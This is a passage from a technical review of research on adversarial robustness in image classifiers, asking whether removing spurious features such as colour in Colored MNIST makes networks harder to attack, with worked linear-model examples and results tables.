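Zhang, Zhang and Li (2020), in *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*, draw a causal graph in which three kinds of cause produce an image X: the label Y; a set M of causes that someone can manipulate, such as the position of a digit; and the remaining causes Z, such as handwriting style. They define a valid attack as an intervention on M, which changes the image but not the label or how the label affects the image.

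Their defence, deep CAMA, learns how the three causes generate images. To classify a new image, it infers the manipulation and then picks the label under which the image is most probable. It can also adjust to unlabelled manipulated images at test time by retraining only the parts that deal with the manipulation. On MNIST it was more accurate than an ordinary network under one-step and PGD attacks, although it had never trained on attacked images, and adjusting at test time raised accuracy by a further 20 to 40%. Deep CAMA draws random samples to make each prediction, which makes its gradients noisy, so gradient masking may explain part of the advantage.

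The definition also fits adversarial attacks poorly. An attacker computes the perturbation from the true label and the network's own gradients, and Zhang, Zhang and Li acknowledge that their design excludes such manipulations. The definition assumes that manipulations are unrelated to the class, but in Colored MNIST the label determines the colour in most images.

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *CausalAdv*, put the attack itself into the graph. Content C and style S together produce the image, and only content determines the label. The perturbation depends on the image, the label and the network's parameters. Content and style are independent in general, but they become linked once the image is fixed. Suppose a photograph of an animal looks dark. Either the animal is dark or the light was poor, so learning that the light was good makes a dark animal more likely. A network can therefore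 use style as evidence about the label:

P(Y|X) = Σₛ P(s|X) · P(Y|X, s).

An imperceptible perturbation hardly changes the style, so the first factor stays roughly the same. They conclude that the attacker exploits the second factor, the association between style and label.

The resulting defence tries to keep this association the same on clean and attacked images. Its training loss has one term for classifying attacked images and another, weighted by λ, for predicting the label from an estimate of the style. With λ at zero, the CausalAdv-M version is the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. Restoring the style term raised adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 51.92% to 54.44% under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 83.56% to 80.42%. Under AutoAttack, with a larger network, adversarial accuracy rose from 49.58% to 51.56%. Nearly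 all of the robustness here comes from training on attacked images, and the causal term adds two or three points. *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention* (2021) criticises earlier causal defences on similar grounds, for needing extra supervision or complicated graphs, or for merely paralleling existing versions of adversarial training.

"Spurious" also has a different meaning in this graph. Style is independent of content, so it carries no information about the label on its own, and the two become associated only once the image is fixed. In Colored MNIST, by contrast, colour alone predicts the label, and debiasing methods look for that kind of association. A classifier could therefore pass every test for colour bias and still have the associations to which *CausalAdv* attributes adversarial examples.

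### Learning from mislabelled adversarial examples

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested directly whether adversarial perturbations contain predictive patterns. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and f scaled to average zero, they distinguish two properties:

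- A feature is useful if E[y · f(x)] is positive, so that it goes with the label on average.
- A useful feature is robust if E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] is also positive, so that it still goes with the label after the worst allowed perturbation δ of each image.

A useful, non-robust feature helps predict the label on ordinary inputs but can stop doing so under an adversarial perturbation. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it does not discourage a network from relying on such features.

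The experiment had four steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, and add a small perturbation that makes the network assign that class.
3. Label the perturbed image with the target class. A picture that still looks like a dog may now have the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on clean images with their correct labels.

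They chose each target at random in one version and based it on the original class in the other, so that every dog might become a "cat". The table gives accuracy on clean test images from CIFAR-10 and from Restricted ImageNet, a version of the ImageNet photo dataset with fewer classes.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
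| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed-target result is lower but is stronger evidence, because if every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will classify clean images of dogs as cats and be wrong every time. The new network could score 43.7% only by learning from the perturbations, so they must contain patterns that also occur in ordinary images of the target class and help to identify it.

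This would also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-target images. The designs that scored higher on clean images were also fooled more often by adversarial examples made for the original network, as one would expect if they had learned the same patterns.

Their other experiment comes closer to debiasing, because it removes features from the data. They started from an unrelated image and altered it until an adversarially trained network's last hidden layer responded as it did to a chosen training image. They then gave the altered image that training image's label. Ordinary training on these "robustified" images produced a network with some resistance to attack, although the training included no attacks. So removing features from data can improve adversarial robustness. But they needed an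 adversarially trained network to determine which features to keep, and they kept everything that network used rather than removing a single named feature.

### How well the result has held up

In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the mislabelling experiment on five medical image datasets, using random targets and an L-infinity budget of 4/255. Networks trained only on the mislabelled images scored 59.24% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. Scores on the other three datasets were also well above chance.

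The same study offers some support for the idea that the two kinds of robustness go together. Adversarial training raised accuracy under AutoAttack from almost zero to between 57% and 74%. It also raised accuracy on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted tissue slides from 24.89% to 45.78%, though accuracy on uncorrupted slides fell from 88.55% to 76.08%. But testing on corrupted slides is different from testing on data where a spurious feature reverses. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) also follows an earlier finding that adversarial training can make a network perform worse when the data change.

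Two early replies, which Ilyas and colleagues report, limit the original result. Gabriel Goh found that the random-target perturbations also shift the robust features slightly, which accounts for a small part of the accuracy. The fixed-target version avoids this. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer to other networks, and a new network trained on them could not classify clean images. Some adversarial examples therefore do not rely on predictive patterns, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that other causes may exist.

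Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how common adversarial bugs are, meaning adversarial examples that exploit a blind spot in one particular network. For each attacked network, they trained four more that differed only in their random seeds. If a perturbation also changes what the other four predict, it has probably altered a predictive pattern in the data. Otherwise, it counts as a bug. Against ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, a sizeable share of the successful attacks at small perturbation budgets were bugs, while at larger budgets most altered predictive patterns.

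If the smallest successful perturbations are often bugs, a classifier can stop using a predictive pattern without changing its ε*. Adversarial training protected networks against both kinds of attack.

Crawford and colleagues also rebuilt the robustified dataset, which was meant to exclude all non-robust features. At a budget of 8/255, a network trained on it in the ordinary way had an adversarial accuracy of only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. They found that the robustified images still contain non-robust features, which would explain the gap. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) report a similar failure for networks that learn without labels, for instance by filling in hidden parts of an image. These networks were still largely non-robust under AutoAttack when they learned from robust features. Non-robust features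 were also of little use to them, and Li and colleagues conclude that such features are shortcuts specific to training with labels.

It is debatable whether "spurious" is the right word for these patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) stresses that they predict labels reliably in new images, even though people can't recognise them. By contrast, colour in Colored MNIST stops being reliable when the environment changes. However, *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unmodified test images on which adversarially robust networks do better than ordinary ones, and attributes the difference to non-robust features that mislead the ordinary networks.

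### Training on plausible counterfactuals

The mislabelling experiment has also led to a debiasing method. In *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025) replaced the adversarial perturbations with plausible counterfactuals. To make one, their method looks for an image that is close to the original, differs from it in few pixel values, gets the target label from the network and has a high estimated density among images of the target class. The density requirement, which keeps the image typical of the target class, is the main difference from an adversarial attack.

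The method was tested on photographs of waterbirds and landbirds in which the background usually matches the bird. The worst group is waterbirds on land, which has only 56 training images. Each perturbed image in the table has a randomly chosen target label.

| Training images | Accuracy on all test images | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 87.56% | 64.97% |
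| PGD perturbations, L-infinity | 86.02% | 61.72% |
| PGD perturbations, Euclidean | 86.08% | 56.58% |
| Plausible counterfactuals | 86.54% | 76.05% |

Training on counterfactuals raised worst-group accuracy by 11 points over ordinary training. The worst group still trailed the average by about ten points, which suggests that the method reduces reliance on the background but does not remove it. All the networks also started from pre-trained weights, so some of the accuracy may come from the pre-training rather than the perturbations. Mouton and colleagues avoided pre-trained weights in their version of the mislabelling experiment because such weights bring in features from elsewhere.

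In the two PGD rows, networks trained on ordinary adversarial perturbations did worse on the worst group than the network trained on the original images. Perhaps an attack that targets "waterbird" adds faint traces of whatever the first network associated with waterbirds, including water. If so, a visible spurious feature can have an imperceptible counterpart that an attacker can use, and the hope that debiasing improves robustness depends on this. Sadiku and colleagues measured accuracy and which parts of the image the networks relied on. They did not attack the finished classifiers, so their result shows less reliance on the background but does not show a larger ε*.

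### Relying on the simplest feature

Another argument for a common cause is about the features a network doesn't use. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which several features each predict the label perfectly but differ in complexity. They measure a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces its decision boundary needs, which is one for a simple feature and several for a feature where the classes alternate in bands.

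Their networks used only the simplest feature. Shuffling it among the examples reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex features had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. Four standard network designs also relied entirely on the digit in images that placed a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck, although one of them could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when the digit was uninformative. In another dataset, the networks still relied on the simple feature, even though it was right only 95% of the time and each complex feature was always right.

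Shah and colleagues argue that this leaves a small margin (the distance from an example to the decision boundary, not a gap between logits). An attacker would have to change many features to fool a classifier that combined them all, but can concentrate on a single feature if the network relies on it alone. They computed a single perturbation that fooled a network on many of the digit-and-vehicle images, and 99.3% of the perturbation's budget went to the digit.

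The results are somewhat encouraging for debiasing. With the simplest feature removed from the synthetic data, the networks learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy. If colour is the simplest feature, removing it should likewise make a network use the rest of the image.

But the argument about distance relies on Euclidean distance. Suppose a classifier adds up d pixel values, and an attacker must shift each one by g to cancel its evidence. Shifting all of them by g is a change of g√d in Euclidean distance but only g in L-infinity. A classifier that combines 50 pixel values is therefore about seven times as robust as one that uses a single value when measured in Euclidean distance, but no more robust when measured in L-infinity.

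The replacement feature can also be more fragile than the one it replaces. In the simplest dataset that Shah and colleagues analyse, the simple feature is −1 for one class and +1 for the other, so a boundary can be 1 away from every example. The complex feature is 0 for one class and either −1 or +1 for the other, so no boundary can be more than 0.5 away from every example. Switching from the simple feature to the complex one therefore halves the largest possible distance. Shah and colleagues also prove that a network with one hidden layer chooses the simple feature even when the complex one would allow a much larger distance, and in that case switching would help. We therefore cannot predict from a feature's simplicity alone whether removing it makes an attack harder.

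Adversarial training did not remove the bias either. It increased the distance somewhat by combining several simple features, but the networks still ignored the complex ones. So a network can become harder to attack without relying any less on simple features. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that this line of work uses semi-synthetic data because there is no general, rigorous definition of a feature. It is less clear how extreme the bias is in ordinary photographs.

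### Many hidden patterns and one visible feature

The case for a common cause concerns many imperceptible, unnamed patterns, whereas debiasing usually removes one visible feature that has already been identified. A statistical model in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) helps show how much this difference matters. Each example has one strong feature, with an average value of +1 or −1 depending on the label, and d weak features, with averages of only +η or −η. All the features have the same random spread σ. The most accurate classifier gives the strong feature a weight of 1 and each weak feature a weight of η.

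With η = 0.1, d = 300 and σ = 1/3, this classifier is almost never wrong on clean data. The strong feature contributes 1 to an average example's score, and the weak ones together contribute 300 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 3, for a total of 4. An attacker who shifts every feature by ε can lower the score by ε times the sum of the weights, which is 1 + 300 × 0.1 = 31. An average example's label therefore changes at ε = 4/31, or about 0.13. Tao and colleagues prove that adversarial accuracy is below 1% at ε = 0.2. If the classifier used only the strong feature, an attacker would need a shift of 1 to change an average example's label, and adversarial accuracy at ε = 0.2 would be about 99%.

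Now treat the strong feature as the shape of a digit, and suppose that the training images also had a colour, which debiasing has removed completely. What remains is the model above, with all 300 weak features, and a shift of 0.13 is still enough. The same calculation shows how many weak features would have to go before the classifier became much harder to attack:

| Weak features the classifier still uses | Shift that changes an average example |
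|---|---|
| 300 | 0.13 |
| 150 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 1.00 |

Removing half of the predictive patterns barely helps. Adversarial examples can therefore exploit predictive patterns, and removing all of them can defeat the attacker, even if removing colour alone achieves almost nothing. The model only shows that this is possible. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) cautions that results from such simple data do not always carry over to images, and gives an example of one that fails on CIFAR-10.

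Debiasing probably won't stop a classifier from using the hidden patterns. IRM penalises reliance on colour because colour predicts the label better in one training environment than in the other, but a faint pattern in a digit's strokes predicts it equally well in both and incurs no penalty. Group DRO needs images sorted into groups, and people can't sort them by a pattern they can't see.

Networks can also learn such patterns from very few examples. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a fixed pattern of random noise to a few training images of one class. One to three images, out of 50,000 or more, were enough for the network to associate the pattern with the class. Adding the pattern to other images then raised the probability of that class, so it worked as a targeted perturbation, although the strongest version was far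 too large to be invisible. Networks generally learned noise spread over the whole image more readily than a small mark in one place. If real datasets contain many such accidental patterns, a list of known spurious features will miss most of them.

Learning to ignore one change does not necessarily help with another, even a closely related one. When Zhang, Zhang and Li trained an ordinary network on vertically shifted digits, it became worse at recognising horizontally shifted ones. In *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) describe how the decision boundary is far from an image in most random directions but very close in a few. This lack of transfer is a problem for defenders because an attacker needs only one of those few directions.

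Debiasing could still raise ε* if the biased baseline was vulnerable mainly because it relied on colour, for instance if a faint tint was enough to fool it. But relying on colour does not always make a network easier to attack, and Moayeri and colleagues argue that a colour cue can raise adversarial accuracy. Even if debiasing does raise ε*, the patterns the network still relies on limit the increase.

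## What linear models predict when colour is removed

In the simplest linear model, removing colour always makes conflicting images harder to attack. It makes aligned images harder to attack only if colour was the weaker signal at each pixel. A strong colour signal protects the images whose labels it supports, because an attacker has to change the coloured pixels a lot to cancel it. Linear models also help explain why adversarial training sometimes increases reliance on a spurious feature and sometimes reduces it.

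### A worked example with two kinds of pixel

In a hypothetical example, a linear classifier separates two classes of image. Some pixel values depend on the core feature and average 0.5 + a in one class and 0.5 − a in the other. Others depend on colour and are either 0.5 + s or 0.5 − s. The absolute weights add up to A on the core pixels and B on the colour pixels.

On an aligned image, both kinds of pixel support the true label and the margin is Aa + Bs. On a conflicting image, colour supports the other label and the margin is Aa − Bs. By the linear distance formula, dividing the margin by ‖w‖₁, which is A + B here, gives the perturbation that flips the label:

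ε* = (Aa + Bs) / (A + B) on aligned images, and

ε* = (Aa − Bs) / (A + B) on conflicting images.

For aligned images, ε* is a weighted average of a and s. A debiased classifier has B = 0, so its ε* equals a on every image. The table uses A = B and a = 0.1.

| Classifier | Aligned images | Conflicting images |
|---|---|---|
| Biased, strong colour (s = 0.5) | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| Biased, faint colour (s = 0.02) | 0.06 | 0.04 |
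| Debiased | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A negative number means that the classifier already gives the wrong label, so the attacker doesn't need to change anything.

Debiasing cuts the perturbation needed on aligned images to a third when colour is strong, but raises it by two thirds when colour is faint. In general, removing colour changes ε* by B(a − s)/(A + B) on aligned images and by B(a + s)/(A + B) on conflicting ones. The change on conflicting images is always positive. On aligned images it is positive when s is smaller than a and negative when s is larger, and the weights affect only its size.

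Strong colour is hard to erase because the attacker must move each coloured pixel value by 0.5 to make it neutral. Colour and the core signal cancel only when the budget reaches 0.3. At that point the attacker has pushed the core signal from 0.1 in favour of the true label to 0.2 against it, while colour still favours the true label by 0.2. The number of coloured values doesn't make the attack harder, because the L-infinity budget lets the attacker change every pixel at once.

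The comparison also depends on how many test images are aligned. Suppose we count ε* as zero whenever the classifier is already wrong. With strong colour, the biased classifier's average ε* is then 0.3 times the share of aligned images, which exceeds the debiased classifier's 0.1 when more than a third are aligned. The biased classifier would therefore beat the debiased one on the pooled training data of Colored MNIST, where 85% of images are aligned and it averages 0.255, but lose to it on the reversed test set, where 10% are aligned and it averages 0.03.

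Logit scale matters here too, because removing the colour weights halves ‖w‖₁. If colour is strong and A and B are both 20, reaching 99% confidence in the wrong label on an aligned image takes a perturbation of 0.41 against the biased classifier and 0.33 against the debiased one. This gap is much smaller than the gap between the perturbations needed to reach the decision boundary, 0.30 and 0.10. For target confidences above about 99.97%, the debiased classifier would need the larger perturbation.

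### How many pixels carry the colour

The number of coloured pixels still matters because it affects how much weight training gives to colour. Suppose colour always matches the label in training and every pixel value has independent noise of the same size. The most accurate linear classifier then weights each pixel value in proportion to its signal. With 100 core pixel values and a = 0.1, the perturbation needed on an aligned image is as follows.

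| Coloured pixel values | Strong colour (s = 0.5) | Faint colour (s = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.098 |
| 100 | 0.43 | 0.087 |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 0.047 |

Debiasing returns every entry to 0.10. It helps most when the colour is a faint tint over a large area, because the tint is reliable evidence when summed over many pixels, but an attacker can erase it by changing each pixel slightly. A large area of strong colour has the opposite effect.

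Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, construct an extreme case of the faint tint. Each image contains one line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. They add a small constant a to every pixel in the vertical class and subtract it in the horizontal class. A linear classifier that sums the pixels classifies every image correctly, but it uses only the overall brightness, not the direction of the line. Fawzi and colleagues show that its robustness, measured in Euclidean distance, shrinks to zero as a does. In L-infinity terms, changing each pixel by a is enough to bring an image to the decision boundary.

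Without the brightness cue, no linear classifier can separate the two classes, because direction depends on how pixels are arranged relative to each other. A more flexible classifier could do much better. Any vertical image differs from any horizontal one by more than 1 at some pixel, so a rule that assigned each image the class of the closest clean image, measured by the largest pixel difference, would withstand any change of up to 0.5. For four-pixel images, Fawzi and colleagues found that a quadratic classifier changed its output only when the perturbation visibly altered the line's direction. Debiasing can therefore raise ε* a great deal, but only if the classifier can learn the core feature.

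### The most robust linear classifier may use only colour

Ordinary training does not aim for robustness, so it is useful to know which features a classifier would use if it did. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, work this out for two classes whose features have means +μ and −μ and independent Gaussian noise. The linear classifier with the highest accuracy under an L-infinity attack of size ε gives feature j this weight:

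- μⱼ − ε if μⱼ is at least ε
- 0 if μⱼ is between −ε and ε
- μⱼ + ε if μⱼ is at most −ε

Each unit of weight on a feature adds |μⱼ| to the average margin but lets the attacker subtract ε. When |μⱼ| is smaller than ε, the attacker subtracts more than the feature adds, so the best classifier ignores that feature.

With a core signal of a = 0.1 and a colour signal of s = 0.5, the best classifier against a budget of 0.2 gives no weight to the core pixels and relies entirely on colour. If s is instead 0.02 and the budget is 0.05, the best classifier ignores colour and uses only the core pixels. The same training goal can therefore produce either a fully biased classifier or a fully debiased one, depending on which signal is larger than the budget. Adding a third class midway between the other two can raise the cutoff for using a signal to 2ε, because neighbouring classes are closer together.

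This selection is specific to L-infinity attacks. For Euclidean attacks on two equally common classes, Dobriban and colleagues prove that the most accurate classifier on clean data is also the most accurate under attack, so there is no reason to drop any feature. In their model, only random noise produces conflicting images. The model describes robustness on data where colour keeps its usual relation to the label, and a strong colour cue helps on such data.

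### Why adversarial training can add a spurious feature

In that model, colour gives evidence of its own about the label. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, consider a case in which spurious features add nothing once the core features are known. The task is to predict a number

Y = ⟨X, θ_opt⟩ + W,

where X is a list of correlated Gaussian features with covariance matrix Σ, W is independent noise with variance σ_w², and θ_opt gives weight only to the core features. With enough data, ordinary training finds θ_opt and ignores the spurious features completely.

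Adversarial training instead minimises the average squared error after the worst perturbation whose L_p size is at most ε. Their Theorem 1 states that this adversarial loss equals

c₂σ_θ² + (c₁σ_θ + ε‖θ‖_q)².

Here σ_θ² = (θ − θ_opt)ᵀΣ(θ − θ_opt) + σ_w² is the squared error without an attack, c₁ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, and c₂ = 1 − c₁². The last term contains the dual norm of the weights, ‖θ‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The proof first shows that the worst perturbation adds exactly ε‖θ‖_q to the absolute error on each example. The error is Gaussian, so its average absolute value is c₁σ_θ. Squaring the enlarged error, averaging and rearranging then gives the formula.

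The dual norm determines how adversarial training spreads weight between features. Training against an L-infinity attack penalises the sum of the absolute weights, and training against a Euclidean (L2) attack penalises their Euclidean length. Training against an L1 attack, which limits the total change over all features, penalises only the largest absolute weight. The table shows the penalised norm for three ways of making nearly the same prediction when a spurious feature is an almost exact copy of the core feature, possibly on a larger scale.

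| Where the weight goes | L1 attack | L2 attack | L-infinity attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half on each, equal scales | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Spurious feature only, three times the scale | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Splitting the weight between features of equal scale reduces the harm from L1 and L2 attacks, because the attacker must divide a limited perturbation between them. It does not help against an L-infinity attack, which can perturb both features by the full amount. L-infinity training therefore encourages a model to use the spurious feature only when that feature has a larger scale and so needs a smaller weight.

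We can make this exact for one core and one spurious feature. Suppose the spurious feature has k times the standard deviation of the core feature, and their correlation is ρ. Setting the slope of the loss to zero shows that L-infinity training gives weight to the spurious feature only if kρ is greater than 1. This is because a unit of weight adds the same penalty on either feature, but reduces the prediction error kρ times as quickly on the spurious one. If the correlation is 0.5, the spurious feature's standard deviation must be more than twice the core feature's.

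Moayeri and colleagues tested the theory on two core and three spurious features, built from five independent random sources. Each core feature mixes the first two sources, while each spurious feature combines a share η of those two sources with a source of its own. All five features start with the same variance. They minimised the adversarial loss and then measured the share of the squared weights that fell on spurious features.

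Under L1 and L2 training, this share grew with the attack budget. Under L1 training, it levelled off at the proportion of features that are spurious (60% when three of the five are), because penalising the largest weight makes all the weights equal. Under L-infinity training, the model ignored the spurious features until the experimenters multiplied them by a large enough factor. Reliance then increased with both the factor and the budget. For η = 0.25, the formula gives a threshold factor of about 2.8.

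They also tested whether this reliance is harmful when the correlation breaks. At η = 0.25, they trained one model on the core features alone and another on all five features, using a scaling factor of 3 for the L-infinity case. They then added random noise to the process that generates the spurious features. Either model could have the lower loss before this change, but the model trained on all five features was consistently more vulnerable to the added noise.

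*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) derives a similar formula for a finite set of training examples. It shows that L-infinity training closely resembles the Lasso, a regression method that penalises the sum of the absolute weights and sets many weights to exactly zero. L2 training resembles ridge regression, which shrinks weights but rarely removes any. On records of 442 diabetes patients with ten measurements each, L-infinity training and the Lasso produced almost indistinguishable weights.

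A sparse model is not necessarily debiased, however. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that every weight becomes zero once the budget is large enough, and their formula for that budget implies that the last weight to reach zero belongs to the feature with the largest covariance with the target. Covariance depends on scale as well as correlation, so a model can keep using a bold colour that usually matches the label after it has dropped a subtle shape that always does.

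During adversarial training, debiasing a model by forbidding it to use colour only shrinks the set of available classifiers. It therefore cannot lower the best achievable adversarial loss on data where colour keeps its usual relation to the label, and it leaves that loss unchanged if L-infinity training would have ignored colour anyway. Removing a faint tint can, however, make an ordinarily trained classifier more robust, because ordinary training does not minimise the adversarial loss.

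### When L-infinity perturbations reduce reliance on colour

Moayeri and colleagues note that their theory can explain why L-infinity training makes a classifier ignore a spurious feature, but not why it sometimes reduces reliance on that feature below the level that ordinary training produces. In their model, ordinary training produces no reliance on the spurious feature.

*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, by Wang, Pan and Wang, starts from a model in which ordinary training uses the spurious feature. The label is +1 or −1. The core attribute always matches it, and the spurious attribute matches it with probability ζ. Each attribute produces a group of Gaussian features with mean +μₙ or −μₙ and covariance Σₙ, where n is 1 for the core attribute and 2 for the spurious one. The separability of an attribute is mₙ = μₙᵀΣₙ⁻¹μₙ, which is larger when its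 two clusters are further apart relative to the noise.

The most accurate linear classifier on the training data gives the spurious features a relative weight τ that satisfies

τ = tanh( ½ ln(ζ/(1 − ζ)) − τm₁m₂/(m₁ + τ²m₂) ).

We can now repeat the earlier worked example with trained weights instead of hand-chosen ones. We use one core feature, one spurious feature, noise with a standard deviation of 1, and ζ = 0.95. Solving the equation and applying the weighted average gives the following values of ε* for an average image, in units of the noise standard deviation.

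| Core signal | Spurious signal | Biased, aligned | Biased, conflicting | Debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.47 | −0.41 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.74 | 1.23 | 2 |

Debiasing improves adversarial robustness more consistently when the original bias does less harm to accuracy. When the core signal is stronger, the trained classifier is already about 94% accurate on conflicting images, and debiasing raises ε* on both aligned and conflicting images. When the spurious signal is stronger, the classifier is only about 28% accurate on conflicting images, and debiasing lowers ε* on aligned images by about a third.

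To study adversarial training, Wang, Pan and Wang replace it with a simpler procedure in two stages:

1. Fit a linear classifier to the clean training data.
2. Shift every training example by the perturbation that most reduces that classifier's margin, then fit a second classifier to the shifted data.

They compare the two classifiers' accuracy on a balanced test set, in which the spurious attribute is unrelated to the label. Real adversarial training computes new perturbations at every step, which makes an exact analysis much harder.

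For an L-infinity attack, the shift reduces each feature's support for the true label by the same amount, ε. This removes a larger fraction of a weak signal than of a strong one, so the second classifier gives more relative weight to whichever feature was stronger. In the table's two cases, with a budget of 0.01, the spurious feature's weight relative to the core feature's rises by almost 3% when the spurious signal is stronger and falls by about 0.5% when the core signal is stronger.

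Wang, Pan and Wang computed the change in test accuracy for signals between 0.5 and 3 at this budget. When the spurious correlation was severe and the spurious feature was more separable than the core feature, both L2 and L-infinity perturbations reduced accuracy on the balanced test set. L-infinity perturbations improved accuracy when the core feature was more separable, even with a severe correlation, and over a broad range of separabilities when the correlation was moderate. L2 perturbations did not consistently improve it. Experiments on synthetic data with two features showed the same patterns, both for the two-stage procedure and for ordinary adversarial training of a linear classifier.

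These experiments cannot distinguish the effects of separability from those of signal size, because with one feature per attribute and equal noise, the more separable feature also has the larger signal. In images, the more separable feature can have the smaller signal at each pixel. If the noise at each pixel has a standard deviation of 0.1, a core signal of 0.1 at 100 pixel values has a separability of 100, while a tint of 0.02 at 5,000 pixel values has a separability of 200. The tint would be easier for a classifier to learn, but an attacker could erase it with a change one-fifth as large. Separability therefore predicts which feature a classifier will rely on, and the signal at each pixel predicts how well that reliance withstands an L-infinity attack.

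### What carries over to deep networks

Near a given image, the linear distance formula also holds approximately for a deep network. The network responds to many faint patterns besides shape and colour, but the weighted average still applies if we treat everything other than colour as one signal, whose strength is the ε* the network would have without colour. Colour then protects aligned images whenever s exceeds that value.

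This makes the condition easy to meet. Carlini and Wagner's attacks changed the label of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with an average perturbation of about 0.009, and even a weak visible tint is usually stronger than that. If the network stopped using a tint but otherwise stayed the same, ε* would fall on aligned images. Moayeri and colleagues test such a case by tinting photographs. The prediction could fail if the network detects colour inefficiently, for instance through filters that respond more strongly to a speckled pattern than to a uniform tint. An attacker could then cancel the tint's effect with a change much smaller than the tint.

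The linear models also assume that core and spurious features occupy different parts of the input. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that this is often untrue of colour. In Colored MNIST, the red and green values of a stroke pixel carry both the digit's shape and its colour. Suppose a linear classifier gives weight uᵢ to the brightness of pixel i (red plus green) and weight v to its colour (red minus green). Its weights on the two values are uᵢ + v and uᵢ − v, and their absolute values add up to twice the larger of |uᵢ| and |v|. If |v| is at most |uᵢ| at every pixel, using colour adds nothing to ‖w‖₁. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, even faint colour then increases ε* on aligned images, and removing the colour lowers ε* again.

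Debiasing can also change what a deep network learns about shape, whereas in the worked example the core signal a stays the same after colour is removed. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a network whose core feature is whether two inputs agree, so neither input is informative alone. It proves that, with the amount of data considered, standard training fails to learn this feature when a simple linear spurious feature is present. In such a case, removing the shortcut could let the network learn the core feature, and ε* could move in either direction. Kirichenko and colleagues found that ordinarily trained networks usually learn the core features anyway, which suggests that the problem is less severe in many photographs.

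Training can also combine the remaining features in a fragile way. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, analyse a network with one hidden layer on data that form k separate clusters divided between two classes. They prove that gradient descent makes each hidden unit respond to an average of clusters instead of a single one. The resulting network fails under Euclidean perturbations of size proportional to √(d/k), where d is the number of inputs, although another network of the same kind could withstand perturbations proportional to √d. If each of the ten digits formed one cluster, the perturbation needed to fool the trained network would be smaller by roughly a factor of three.

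Li, Pan and colleagues also prove that the network becomes robust if it learns to label each cluster separately, and their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 provide evidence that finer labels help. Debiasing does not provide such labels. The two-class version of Colored MNIST groups five digits under each label, so a network debiased on it might remain fragile for a reason unrelated to colour. However, the proof does not cover L-infinity attacks.

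Deep networks may also show the sparsity that linear theory predicts for L-infinity training. *Releasing Inequality Phenomenon in ℓ∞-norm Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation* (2023) reports that L-infinity training concentrates a network's reliance on a few pixels. Random noise at those pixels then harms the network more than it harms an ordinarily trained one. The attack norm also mattered in Moayeri and colleagues' tests of ImageNet models, where L2 training increased reliance on backgrounds more than L-infinity training did.

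## Results in which invariance or fairness lowers adversarial robustness

Requiring a classifier to ignore colour adds a constraint beyond accuracy. Researchers have studied other constraints more closely, and some make classifiers easier to attack. Requiring the same answer wherever an object appears in an image can remove most of the signal that a simple classifier uses. Requiring equal error rates across groups can move the decision boundary closer to the data. Colour invariance has a similar effect only if much of the classifier's robustness came from colour.

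### What a shift-invariant linear classifier can use

Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, study circular shifts, which slide an image sideways or up and down and bring whatever leaves one edge back in at the opposite edge. A shift-invariant classifier gives an image and all its shifted copies the same label. They prove that a linear classifier with this property can separate two classes only by their mean brightness. The argument has three steps:

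1. Average an image's score over all its shifted copies. Every weight meets every pixel once, so the average depends only on the image's mean brightness.
2. If all copies from one class score above the threshold and all copies from the other score below it, their averages do too. The two classes therefore cannot overlap in mean brightness.
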